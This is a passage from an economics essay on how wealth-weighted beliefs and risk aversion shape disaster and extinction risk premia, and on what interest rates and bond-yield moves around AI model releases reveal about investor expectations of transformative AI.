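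The premium also depends on whether opinions move together. Suppose optimists own a fifth of wealth and both groups raise their estimates of disaster risk, the pessimists from 1.7 to 2.5 percent and the optimists from 0.1 to 1.25 percent. The premium rises from 1.7 to 5.2 percent, partly because the optimists now sell less insurance. Now suppose two groups with equal wealth both start at 1.7 percent, and one moves to 3.3 percent while the other moves to 0.1 percent. The average estimate stays the same, but the premium falls from 4.7 to 0.9 percent. A public warning about AI that frightened some investors and left others more confident could therefore reduce the reward for bearing disaster risk.

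These results require someone to sell the insurance and be able to pay. Chen and colleagues point out that sellers would probably have to set aside collateral, and that buyers would worry about default, because disasters change prices suddenly. This is a serious limitation for AI risk, because an optimist who has put most of her wealth into AI companies may lose it in an AI disaster, just when she has to pay. With less insurance, the premium would fall less than in the model, though optimists could still affect prices by buying shares from pessimists.

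### Differences in risk aversion have a weaker effect

A small group of people who are more tolerant of risk, but no more optimistic, lowers the premium less than a small group of optimists does. When Chen and colleagues gave everyone the same beliefs but one group a γ of 4 and the other a γ of 2, the tolerant group needed 60 percent of all wealth to bring the premium below 2 percent. Optimism and tolerance of risk reinforce each other. If the group with γ = 2 also thinks the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year instead of 1.7 percent, it can cut the premium to 2.5 percent with a fifth of all wealth.

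*Safe Assets* (Barro, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, 2014) models disaster risk in an economy where people differ only in risk aversion. Every year there is a 4 percent chance that output falls by 32 percent. Half the population is relatively tolerant of risk and half is relatively cautious. The tolerant borrow from the cautious by issuing safe bonds, and use the money to buy risky assets. The cautious receive a fixed payment even after a disaster, so the tolerant bear more of the loss.

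In the most unequal case that Barro and colleagues report, half the population has a γ of 3.1 and the other half has a γ of 8.7. The more tolerant half owns, on average, 92 percent of the risky assets and 77 percent of all wealth. The premium on shares is 4.2 percent, about the historical average for shares in companies without debt. A single representative agent would need a γ of 3.86 to produce the same premium, but the plain average of the two values is 5.9, so anyone inferring γ from prices in this economy would think the population much more tolerant of risk than it is.

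But this depends on a large difference between people. Values of 3.6 and 4.25 produce the same premium, and their plain average is 3.93, barely above the market's 3.86. The Swedish estimates, which varied little between groups of households, are closer to this second case. In the version published in 2022, Barro and colleagues found that their model could also reproduce the high concentration of wealth and share ownership in the data. That is consistent with bold people becoming rich, but inheritance can concentrate wealth too.

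### Why a low premium fits both explanations

Suppose a contract that pays $1 after a 40 percent disaster costs 10 cents, and ignore discounting. If there is a single representative agent, each of these combinations explains the price:

| γ of the representative agent | Value of $1 in the disaster | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.67 | 6.0% |
| 2 | $2.78 | 3.6% |
| 4 | $7.72 | 1.3% |

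If the price then fell to 5 cents, beliefs or attitudes might have changed, or wealth might have moved to people who were already optimistic or tolerant.

Even a survey of everyone's portfolios would not show whether people take risks because they are optimistic or because they are risk-tolerant. Both kinds of people buy more shares, sell insurance, and lose more in a disaster.

A high risk premium is also hard to interpret, because investors' pessimism can raise it. In *Asset Prices with Heterogeneity in Preferences and Beliefs*, Bhamra and Uppal (2010) solved a model in which two groups of investors differ in both preferences and beliefs. Neither kind of difference alone could produce a premium as large as the one in real markets. To get close, they had to assume that investors were too pessimistic about economic growth on average. An economist who ruled out such pessimism would have to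 attribute the premium to something else, such as high risk aversion.

Gambles with known odds can separate the two explanations. The Bank of Italy's question gave the probability, so a low offer could not reflect pessimism about the odds unless people distrusted the question. For AI, researchers would also have to ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is and compare the answers of rich and poor.

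Polling people of different incomes on whether AI worries them would only partly answer this, because the averaging formulas use probabilities. Someone may be very worried about losing her job or being scammed and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. The closest evidence is Bender, Choi and colleagues' survey, in which millionaires had fairly ordinary beliefs about markets and the economy. This suggests that the gap between 1 and 10 percent in the example is too wide, though the survey was not about AI catastrophe.

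A planner should treat beliefs and preferences differently. If the rich are more willing to gamble at agreed odds, nobody has made a mistake, and the objection is that their preference gets too much weight. If they think a catastrophe is unlikely, they may be right or wrong, and weighting everyone's estimate equally does not make the average more accurate. Ten well-informed investors could know more than ninety people who have never looked into the matter, but they could also have talked themselves into a belief that suits their investments. A planner should therefore use the best available estimate of the probability, whoever holds it, and decide separately how to weight people's preferences and losses.

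### How booms and crashes change the weights

As in the example economy, risk-tolerant people gain more than others in a boom and lose more in a crash, so the market becomes more risk-averse in bad times. In *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold*, Gârleanu and Panageas (2010) credit this result to Dumas (1989), who showed it, and to Chan and Kogan (2002), who emphasised it.

Gârleanu and Panageas stop one group from ending up with almost all the wealth in their model by having people die and giving everyone the same endowment at birth, whatever their attitude to risk. Barro and colleagues do so by having people switch at random between the tolerant and the cautious type. A long calm period still shifts wealth toward the tolerant.

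The effect is modest when people differ only in risk aversion. In one of Barro and colleagues' examples, the tolerant half has risk aversion γ of 3.3 and the cautious half has 5.6. The tolerant half normally owns 67 percent of wealth. A disaster reduces this to 62.6 percent, and ten years later it has recovered only to 65.4 percent. After 40 years without a disaster it is 71.1 percent. Weighted by these shares, the harmonic mean of γ is 3.8 normally, 3.9 after the disaster and 3.7 after the calm period. Changes this small would be hard to detect in prices.

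Disagreement about probabilities can have a much larger effect. In the economy of 100 people with log utility, suppose the rich put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 percent, everyone else puts it at 10 percent, and nobody learns from experience. Each calm year, the rich collect insurance premiums and pay no claims. Their share of wealth changes as follows.

| | Wealth share of the rich | Market's probability | Average over people |
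|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 47.5% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| After ten calm years | 70.1% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| After a disaster in the first year | 8.3% | 9.3% | 9.1% |

The market's probability changes just as a statistician's estimate would if she began undecided between the two views and revised her opinion each year, even though no investor has changed their mind. The price of insurance fell over the ten years because the optimists became richer, but an economist who saw it fall might conclude that investors had learned that the world was safer.

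The last row is an extreme case in which the rich lose almost 90 percent of their consumption in the disaster, while everyone else consumes about 5 percent more than before, even though total consumption falls by 40 percent. Real insurers would default, or regulators would stop them from selling so much cover.

The changes are slower in Chen and colleagues' main example, because disasters are rarer and fewer investors are optimists. Optimists who start with 10 percent of wealth have 12.2 percent after 50 years without a disaster, 6 percent after one disaster and 1.4 percent after three. Even if the pessimists are right that the risk of disaster is 1.7 percent a year, there is a 43 percent chance that 50 years pass without one. Optimists can therefore prosper for a long time while being wrong, so their survival is weak evidence that they judged the risk correctly.

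Prices also become less stable after a disaster. Chen and colleagues simulated two 50-year histories in which the chance of disaster varied over time and optimists began with a tenth of the wealth. In the history without disasters, the premium stayed below 2 percent almost nine tenths of the time. In the other, three disasters reduced the optimists' ability to sell insurance, and the premium varied between 0.5 and 9.2 percent.

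### Top incomes and later share returns

If rich people hold more shares because they are bolder or more optimistic, a shift of income towards them should raise share prices and lower later returns. Toda and Walsh tested this in *The Equity Premium and the One Percent* (2020) and found that when the top 1 percent's fraction of American income rose, shares tended to return less relative to safe assets over the following year.

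A share boom could explain the relation between high top incomes and low later returns, because it raises both top incomes and share prices, and high prices often precede low returns whatever the distribution of income. Toda and Walsh found that the relation remained after they controlled for share prices relative to dividends and for other common predictors of returns. They also used changes in estate tax rates to isolate changes in inequality that the stock market had not caused. This makes the result more convincing, though governments may change taxes for reasons that also affect shares.

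Data from other countries also fit the explanation. The relation was stronger in relatively closed economies than in small, open European ones, where foreign investors have more influence on share prices. Toda and Walsh's test supports the idea that the distribution of income affects the price of risk. But their theory covers differences in either risk aversion or beliefs, so the test doesn't show whether rich investors are less risk-averse or more optimistic.

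### What this means after an AI boom

Suppose that in the log economy only the rich hold AI shares, and a boom in those shares doubles their wealth while everyone else's stays the same. The rich then own 64 percent of all wealth, and the market's probability of disaster falls from 5.7 to 4.2 percent. If a crash instead halved their original wealth, the market's probability would rise to 7.2 percent. In both cases, the average of people's own probabilities, counting each person equally, would be 9.1 percent.

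After a real boom, low compensation for disaster risk may therefore partly reflect gains by people more willing to bear that risk, so treating it as a new public judgement that AI is safe would be a mistake. A crash could also raise the price of protection without any new information about the danger, because the people who had been most willing to bear the risk would have less money.

The size of the effect depends on who profits from the boom. Many of the gains go to index funds and pension plans, whose members may have ordinary attitudes. People who bought AI shares early were optimistic about AI's commercial success, but not necessarily about its safety. Someone may buy the shares because she expects AI to become extremely powerful, and fear a catastrophe for the same reason. If the boom mainly enriched people like her, the probability of disaster implied by market prices could rise.

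## What prices can record about disaster and about extinction

Few people trade claims that pay out only after a disaster, so economists mostly study disaster risk through shares and safe bonds. A survivable disaster affects the returns on both, which gives some evidence of how much investors dislike it. Extinction risk affects these returns differently, because nobody would be left to spend the money.

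### How a survivable disaster affects shares and bonds

Suppose that each year there is a probability p of a disaster that cuts everyone's consumption, and the payoff on shares, by a fraction b. Marginal utility then rises to (1−b)^(−γ) times its normal level. Shares lose value just when people most need money, so investors demand an extra expected return of

p × b × [(1−b)^(−γ) − 1].

A bond that still pays in full is especially useful after a disaster, so investors accept a lower return on it. The safe interest rate falls by

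p × [(1−b)^(−γ) − 1].

*The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (Pindyck and Wang, working paper 2009, journal version 2013) gives formulas for the premium on shares and the safe rate that include disaster terms. Under constant relative risk aversion with γ = 2, those terms imply that a 1 percent yearly chance of losing 40 percent adds 0.7 percentage points to the premium and takes 1.8 points off the safe rate. Doubling the probability doubles both effects, and doubling γ almost quadruples them.

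Rietz proposed in 1988 that rare disasters could explain why American shares had returned so much more than safe bonds. Many economists doubted it because they thought his disasters were too large and too frequent. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, checked their objection against the history of 35 countries. Excluding the demobilisations after the world wars, he found 60 occasions on which output per person fell by 15 percent or more, with an average fall of 29 percent. That is a probability of 1.7 percent a year for each country.

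The table applies the two formulas to Barro's 60 disasters.

| γ | Extra premium if every disaster cost 29% | Extra premium with the actual sizes | Fall in the safe rate with the actual sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points | 5.2 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | 11.5 points |

With γ = 4, disasters alone can explain a premium of about the historical size. But 85 percent of that premium comes from the ten worst cases, all during the Second World War, in which output fell by 45 to 64 percent. An economist who thought such collapses were now half as likely would need a higher γ to explain the same premium.

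The last column overstates the fall in the safe rate, because government bonds are not always safe in a disaster. Between 1929 and 1932, American shares lost 16.5 percent a year after inflation while short-term government bills gained 9.3 percent. In Germany during the First World War, shares lost 26.4 percent a year and bills lost 15.6 percent. Barro therefore allows for partial default on government bills. An AI disaster that ruined public finances would resemble the German case, and fear of it would lower bond yields much less than the formula suggests.

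Later work has not settled on one value of γ. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, used data on more countries and again matched the average premium with a level of risk aversion they considered reasonable. *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks* adds slow changes in the growth rate and its volatility, and needs a γ of about 6.

### Inferring catastrophe risk from ordinary share returns

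History provides little evidence about disasters that have never happened, such as a large biological attack. Pindyck and Wang therefore looked for the probabilities that investors seemed to have in mind. They also tried to separate investors' beliefs from their risk aversion, which is impossible with a single price.

They assume that the economy's capital fluctuates a little all the time and also suffers sudden shocks. They estimate how large the fluctuations are, how often shocks arrive and how much they destroy from American share returns between 1947 and 2008. The estimates use three features of those returns: the variance, the skewness (whether large losses are more common than large gains) and the excess kurtosis (how common extreme returns of either kind are). Given these estimates, they infer γ from the premium on shares, 6.6 percent a year.

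The resulting γ is 3.07. A shock arrives about every 1.4 years and destroys 4 percent of capital on average. The chance of a shock that destroys at least 15 percent of capital is 1.7 percent a year, or 57 percent over 50 years.

The method is ingenious, but its γ is weak evidence of how investors feel about catastrophes. In the formula, ordinary fluctuations account for 5.6 of the premium's 6.6 percentage points, and shocks of 15 percent or more account for only 0.3. The estimate also requires consumption to be as volatile as share prices, which Pindyck and Wang call an inevitable limitation of their simple model. Actual consumption is much steadier, which is why Mankiw and Zeldes needed a γ of about 100 to explain the premium from all families' spending.

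The probabilities of the largest disasters are even less reliable. No shock of 10 percent or more occurred in the period studied, so the estimates are extrapolated from small shocks using an assumed curve. On that curve, a loss of 45 percent or more happens about once in 1.4 million years, but Barro's 35 countries suffered ten falls in output of that size in a single century. Small errors in measuring returns can also change the estimates greatly. If the excess kurtosis were a fifth higher, the implied chance of losing at least 30 percent would more than double.

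### Where an investor's preference becomes society's

Pindyck and Wang use their estimates to price insurance. Full cover against every shock would cost about 48 percent of consumption each year. Cover against shocks of 15 percent or more would cost just over 7 percent, roughly twice the expected payout, and cover against shocks of 20 percent or more would cost nearly 3 percent.

They then measure what society should pay to prevent the shocks as the highest permanent consumption tax that the representative consumer would accept in return. At their baseline values, their equations imply a tax of about 52 percent to eliminate all shocks and about 8 percent to eliminate only those that destroy at least 15 percent of capital. The first figure is high mainly because shocks destroy 3 percent of capital in an average year. Removing them would raise average growth from 2 percent to 5 percent even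 if nobody changed how much they invested.

Pindyck and Wang estimate γ from share returns because these reflect the "marginal" investor who sets prices, whereas figures for the whole economy reflect an "average" person. They then calculate the acceptable tax by solving a social planner's problem in which the planner has the marginal investor's γ. This makes no difference if everyone is identical, but if people differ, a planner who reproduces the market's choices must weight people as the market does, as Negishi showed. The acceptable tax then depends on a judgement about whose losses count.

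The model also assumes that all capital, including people's skills, can be traded, so it leaves out workers who cannot insure their future wages but would still pay the tax.

For moderate disasters, it makes little difference whose γ the planner uses. Replacing 3.07 with 5.24, the average that Calvet, Campbell and colleagues estimated for Swedish households, raises the tax for eliminating shocks of 15 percent or more from about 8 percent to only about 9 percent. The choice matters much more for extreme disasters. To remove a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of a year's consumption, someone with γ = 3.07 would give up 2.6 percent of that consumption, and someone with γ = 5.24 would give up 8.8 percent. A planner who took γ from the market could therefore spend far too little on preventing the worst survivable disasters.

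All these calculations concern lost consumption. Martin and Pindyck, in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that most economic research on catastrophes leaves out deaths. They convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption and find that society would pay 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. The conversion requires estimates of the value of a life, which share and bond prices do not provide.

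### Why investors receive no premium for extinction risk

The price of an asset is the average, over all possible futures, of its payoff multiplied by the stochastic discount factor. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that this factor should be zero after extinction, assuming that investors place no value on payments nobody can receive. Payoffs after extinction then add nothing to the price of any asset.

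Suppose a bond that pays $1 next year costs 97 cents, and a share with an expected payoff of $1 costs 92 cents. Investors then learn of a 1 percent chance that everyone will die before either asset pays. Both prices fall by 1 percent, to about 96 cents and 91 cents. If people survive, the bond now returns 4.1 percent instead of 3.1, and the share 9.8 percent instead of 8.7. But after accounting for the 1 percent chance of receiving nothing, both expected returns are unchanged.

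The higher return in the surviving world therefore compensates investors for the chance of not being paid, but not for the loss of life itself. Shares also earn no more than bonds for bearing this risk, because extinction sets the return on both to −100 percent (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*).

The risk of disaster and the risk of extinction move the safe interest rate in opposite directions. The table assumes γ = 2 and a 1 percent yearly chance of each event.

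| | 40% loss that people survive | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an extra dollar afterwards | 2.78 times normal | Zero |
| Safe interest rate | Falls 1.8 points | Rises 1 point |
| Premium on shares | Rises 0.7 points | No change |

### Extinction risk as a form of impatience

A person who saves a dollar must wait for the benefit and may not live to enjoy it. She may also be richer by then and value an extra dollar less. For small rates and a known growth path, the interest rate that persuades her to save is

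r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is her impatience (the rate at which she discounts future utility), δ is the yearly probability of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. Extinction risk enters in the same way as impatience. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and growth is 1 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent, and a δ of 1 percent would raise it to 4.

Faster growth would also raise the rate, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. In an example from Chow and colleagues with log utility and a ρ of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year implies an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent, their threshold for transformative AI, implies 31 percent. By the same formula, growth of 1 percent and a 29 percent yearly chance of extinction would also give 31 percent. An economist who saw only the interest rate could not tell whether investors expected rapid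 growth or extinction.

There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more and spend more on education. They also cite a finding that people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A person who expects to die early can still leave savings to her children. Extinction would remove that motive too, so people could respond to it more strongly.

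The evidence on shared risks is weaker. In a 1993 study, Russett and Slemrod asked Americans about nuclear war. Pindyck and Wang cite the study as evidence that fear of war reduced saving, while Chow and colleagues say it found that fearful people saved more. Even a clear result would not be conclusive, because many people expect to survive a nuclear war and might save to prepare for it.

### Comparing two assets that pay on the same date

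Andrews and Farboodi propose a way to check whether a change in the probability of extinction can explain a movement in prices. It uses two assets that pay on the same future date and at no other time. Write M for the stochastic discount factor and Y₁ and Y₂ for the two payoffs. Then

price of asset 1 / price of asset 2 = E[M × Y₁] / E[M × Y₂],

where E is the probability-weighted average. Futures in which M is zero add nothing to the top or the bottom. The probability that M is above zero multiplies both, so it cancels, and the ratio depends only on what investors expect if people are still alive and trading.

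Suppose an ordinary government bond costs 40 cents and an inflation-linked one costs 60 cents, and both are due in 20 years. If investors come to believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction before then, the prices fall to 36 cents and 54 cents, but the ratio of the first to the second is still two thirds. If investors instead come to expect lower inflation, the ratio rises because the ordinary bond becomes relatively more valuable. The due dates must match because a bond due in 20 years is exposed to many more years of extinction risk than one due in two years.

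A change in the ratio proves that something other than the probability of extinction has changed, though that probability may have changed too. A constant ratio does not prove that fear of extinction has grown, since greater impatience would also lower both prices in proportion. Andrews and Farboodi applied the test to American government bonds around the release of new AI models and found that the ratio moved at long maturities, so extinction fears alone could not explain the price changes.

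The test also can't distinguish extinction from extreme abundance, because both would have the same effect on asset prices. If AI made everyone so rich that an extra dollar was worthless, the stochastic discount factor would be zero, as it would be with extinction.

### Why prices do not reveal the acceptable probability

If an economist could measure ρ, γ and expected growth exactly, she could work out δ from interest rates. She would then know how likely investors thought extinction was, but not what probability of it they would accept in exchange for a given gain.

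The acceptable extinction probability depends on the value of a year of life, and so on ū, the constant utility of being alive. Asset prices depend on marginal utility, u′(c), which ū does not affect. Andrews and Farboodi make a similar point in their model, where utility after extinction can take any value without changing prices, as long as it does not depend on what people own.

Two hypothetical countries have the same consumption, and their people have log utility and the same beliefs about the future, so all their bonds and shares have the same prices. But a year of life is worth six years of consumption in the first country and two in the second. If AI offered a lasting 6 percent rise in consumption, people in the first country would accept at most about a 1 percent chance of extinction, and people in the second would accept up to about 3 percent.

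The difference would show up in other markets. People in the first country would pay more for safer cars and demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, because those choices trade money against the risk of death. Buying or selling a bond doesn't make its owner any safer, so bond prices don't reflect that trade-off. Jones therefore had to take the value of life from other evidence before he could calculate an acceptable risk from AI.

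This argument assumes that total utility is a sum over years, as in Andrews and Farboodi's model. With some more complicated preferences, the value of being alive could affect how people choose between assets. An economist would then need to know the exact form of those preferences to recover v from prices, and the evidence reviewed so far gives conflicting estimates even of γ.

### Do low interest rates show that investors are not alarmed?

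A weaker claim is that prices show whether investors are worried. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this case in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). If investors expected AI to bring either rapid growth or likely extinction, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should have been high, but they were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or markets were badly underestimating it.

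The argument does rule out some beliefs. If most wealthy investors had expected a 20 percent chance of extinction every year, they would have had little reason to lend for 30 years at 2 percent. But interest rates are a poor guide to smaller risks. An extinction risk δ of 0.5 percent a year, which adds up to 14 percent over 30 years, raises the interest rate by half a point, and a modest change in expected growth could easily hide that.

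Fear of survivable disasters can also cancel the effect of extinction risk on the safe rate. With γ = 2, a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises the safe rate by one point, and a 0.56 percent chance of a 40 percent loss lowers it by one point. Investors who feared both would lend at the same rate as investors who feared neither. The premium on shares would rise by about 0.4 points, but expected returns are very hard to measure that precisely.

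Unequal gains from AI could also push rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the premium on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people who set the price of safe bonds in such a model may own few of the assets that gain from AI, and may expect their wages to lose value. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that rates can be low even when people expect enormous change.

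Finally, interest rates reflect the beliefs of people with money to lend. In the example economy with log utility, suppose the ten rich people think the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 percent and everyone else thinks it is 2 percent. The interest rate then rises by about 1.1 percentage points, whereas it would rise by 1.8 if it reflected the average belief across everyone.

Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that wealthy investors do not think extinction is very likely soon, but weak evidence that they think the danger is negligible, and no evidence that they find it acceptable. Someone horrified by a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction and someone who finds it acceptable for the sake of progress would both ask for an extra half a percentage point of interest, because neither can reduce the risk by refusing to lend.

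## What bond and stock prices have shown about AI

At the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the real interest rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this and other low rates to argue, as described in the previous section, that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Later research found that long-term yields tend to fall around the release of new AI models. Economists disagree about why, and much of the disagreement is about whose consumption determines the price of a safe bond.

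### How high interest rates should have been

Chow and colleagues calculated the interest rate that a given forecast of AI progress would imply. In their model, everyone has log utility and discounts future utility by 1 percent a year, and consumption grows by 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. They based the chance of its arrival on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2 percent a year until 2030, 3 percent until 2036 and 4 percent after that. When it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year.

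The 30-year real rate in this model is 5.9 percent. With no chance of transformative AI, it would be 2.8 percent, which is well above the actual 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues therefore relied on the difference between the model's two rates and repeated the calculation for other forecasts.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
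| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecasts) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates never rose above 5 percent in the data, which go back to 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. The last two rows are therefore good evidence that wealthy investors in 2022 did not, as a group, expect transformative AI within five or ten years.

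The first two rows are much harder to test. In 2022 alone, the 30-year rate rose two percentage points, from −0.4 to 1.6 percent, and Chow and colleagues thought the likely causes were inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Nobody could have distinguished a half-point effect of AI within a movement that large.

Even a very high interest rate would not have shown whether investors were hopeful or afraid about AI. In Chow and colleagues' model, the 30-year rate rises only from 5.8 percent when transformative AI has no chance of killing everyone to 6.3 percent when it is certain to.

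According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the work compares countries and finds that medium-term real interest rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Several earlier studies, often using short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relation. But no country in such data has grown at close to 30 percent a year, so the comparison is only a rough guide to an AI boom. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

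One possible reason is that economic growth can take different forms, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues. Suppose AI makes people better off mainly through products that nobody can buy today, such as a drug that slows ageing. An extra dollar might then be worth more in the future than now, because there would be better things to spend it on. People would have a reason to save, and interest rates would not need to rise.

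### Whose expectations the rate reflects

The model also assumes that AI benefits everyone equally. If a small elite took all the gains, everybody else would still want to save, and interest rates might hardly move. Chow and colleagues answered that asset prices can be "crudely thought of as reflecting a wealth-weighted average across investors". On that view, the elite's wish to spend some of its future wealth early would have the most influence on interest rates. Chow and colleagues also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30 percent a year without most people benefiting.

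The first answer works only if future winners can borrow against their gains. A founder whose shares are worth $10 million today and may be worth $10 billion in 2040 cannot borrow billions now, and someone who will start a successful AI company in 2035 cannot borrow against it at all. A wealth-weighted average weights people by the wealth they already have.

Market prices also weight beliefs about AI by wealth. Suppose the owners of a tenth of all wealth see a 45 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, and everyone else thinks it impossible. With log utility, the market's probability is 4.5 percent. Judging by the table, that would raise the 30-year rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a small group of investors could be convinced that transformative AI was near without visibly affecting bond prices.

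A commenter on the original post went further and argued that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". On this view, prices can only combine what traders have thought about, and the few who had thought about AI controlled too little money to affect prices.

Chow and colleagues replied that the argument would apply to every bet against a market price, because anyone who makes one believes that others have missed something. Government bonds trade in some of the largest and most efficient markets. If the 30-year rate should have been three percentage points higher, investors could have made about $1 trillion by betting against long-term Treasury bonds. Some big investors had thought about AI. Cathie Wood, an asset manager, expected human-level AI within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son raised $100 billion for a SoftBank fund, expecting superintelligence by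 2047.

This shows that the idea was available to investors, but not that they would have bet on it. Another commenter pointed out that Jane Street, a large trading firm, does not make bets on interest rates that may take years to pay off. The bet also does little for an investor who is right about AI. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden extinction could come before rates rise, in which case she would never profit. If AI instead made everybody rich, she would profit when she hardly needed the money. Someone who expected either outcome might prefer to spend more now, but no one's personal spending is large enough to change the interest rate on US government debt.

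The objection has weakened since 2022. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI will affect interest rates, and PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, has published its own analysis. There is also some direct evidence that bond prices respond to news about AI.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields changed when investors learned something new about AI. They identified 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. They tracked yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after.

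On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of that size raises the price of a bond paying out in 20 years by about 2 percent. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is plausible because companies sometimes give outside experts early access to a model. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds both followed this pattern. In OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026), the two economists say they were "very, very surprised", since faster growth should normally raise yields.

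Many other things moved bond prices in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year, and measured how yields moved around those. After adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, they found that if AI releases had no effect, movements as large as the real ones would occur about 4 percent of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13 percent over the longer window. Together, the 30 releases are therefore suggestive evidence rather than proof.

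The evidence is stronger after separating the releases by what people seem to have learned from them. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a question on when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. A fall that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time over the shorter window and 4 percent of the time over the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13 releases.

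Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few unusual dates explained the result. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, for example, which could have led frightened investors to buy government bonds. Removing any one release made little difference. Removing certain combinations of two or three made the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fell. The result for long-term bonds also held when they compared the releases with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and other dates on which yields often move. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell on average. The later releases fit the same pattern.

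Oddly, yields fell after good news about AI progress but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" news may not have been very bad. In another Metaculus forecast, the probability that human-level AI will exist by 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases, but also by 0.5 points around the other 13. This is weak support for their explanation, because the forecast was already above 95 percent by late 2023 and could hardly rise after that.

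### What a single representative agent would have to believe

The simplest interpretation treats the bond market as one representative agent. The interest rate is then roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg − (an allowance for uncertainty about g),

as in the earlier formula, except that δ is now the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or extreme abundance.

Andrews and Farboodi applied this to the rates investors could lock in for lending starting ten years ahead. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. The fall was about the same however far ahead the lending started. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered the more distant rates by more, so they concluded that it explained little of the fall.

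That leaves two explanations, or a mixture of them. If δ did not change, γ times the change in g must equal −0.098, so with γ = 2, each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. If g did not change, each release lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

Both explanations are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the first would lower expected annual growth by a total of 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the normal growth rate. The second would lower the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. Investors would have had to start with a probability at least that high, and a yearly risk of 2.93 percent means about a 45 percent chance over 20 years. It would also be strange for extreme outcomes to start seeming less likely just when forecasters were predicting that general AI would arrive sooner. Andrews and Farboodi call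 the figures surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

The first figure also depends on whose γ the economist uses. Each release would have lowered expected growth by 0.098 percentage points under log utility (γ = 1), but by 0.019 percentage points with the Swedish average γ of 5.24.

Greater fear of a survivable disaster would also lower these rates. Andrews and Farboodi mention this explanation but do not quantify it. A constant yearly risk of disaster lowers near and distant rates by the same amount, which matches what they found. By the earlier formula for the safe rate, if γ is 2 and a disaster would destroy 40 percent of consumption, the yearly probability of disaster would have to rise by 0.055 percentage points per release, or about 1.7 points over all 30. If γ is 4, it would have to rise by only 0.015 points per release. The fall in yields is therefore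 consistent with either less fear of extinction or more fear of a survivable disaster. An economist who assumes that rich, bold investors set the price will infer a larger rise in the probability of a survivable disaster than one who assumes that investors are cautious.

### When the people who buy safe bonds do not benefit from AI

Other explanations do not assume a single representative agent. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution summarises, the safe interest rate falls despite much faster growth. This can happen because the people who set the price of safe bonds do not share in the gains, so their consumption can fall while total consumption rises.

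The effect can be large. Suppose workers account for 80 percent of consumption and AI owners for 20 percent, and everyone has γ = 2 and an impatience of 1 percent. Investors expect workers' consumption to fall by 1 percent a year and the owners' to grow by 20 percent, so total consumption grows by 3.2 percent in the first year. A representative agent with that growth rate would require an interest rate of 7.4 percent, but workers, who expect to be poorer, would lend at −1 percent.

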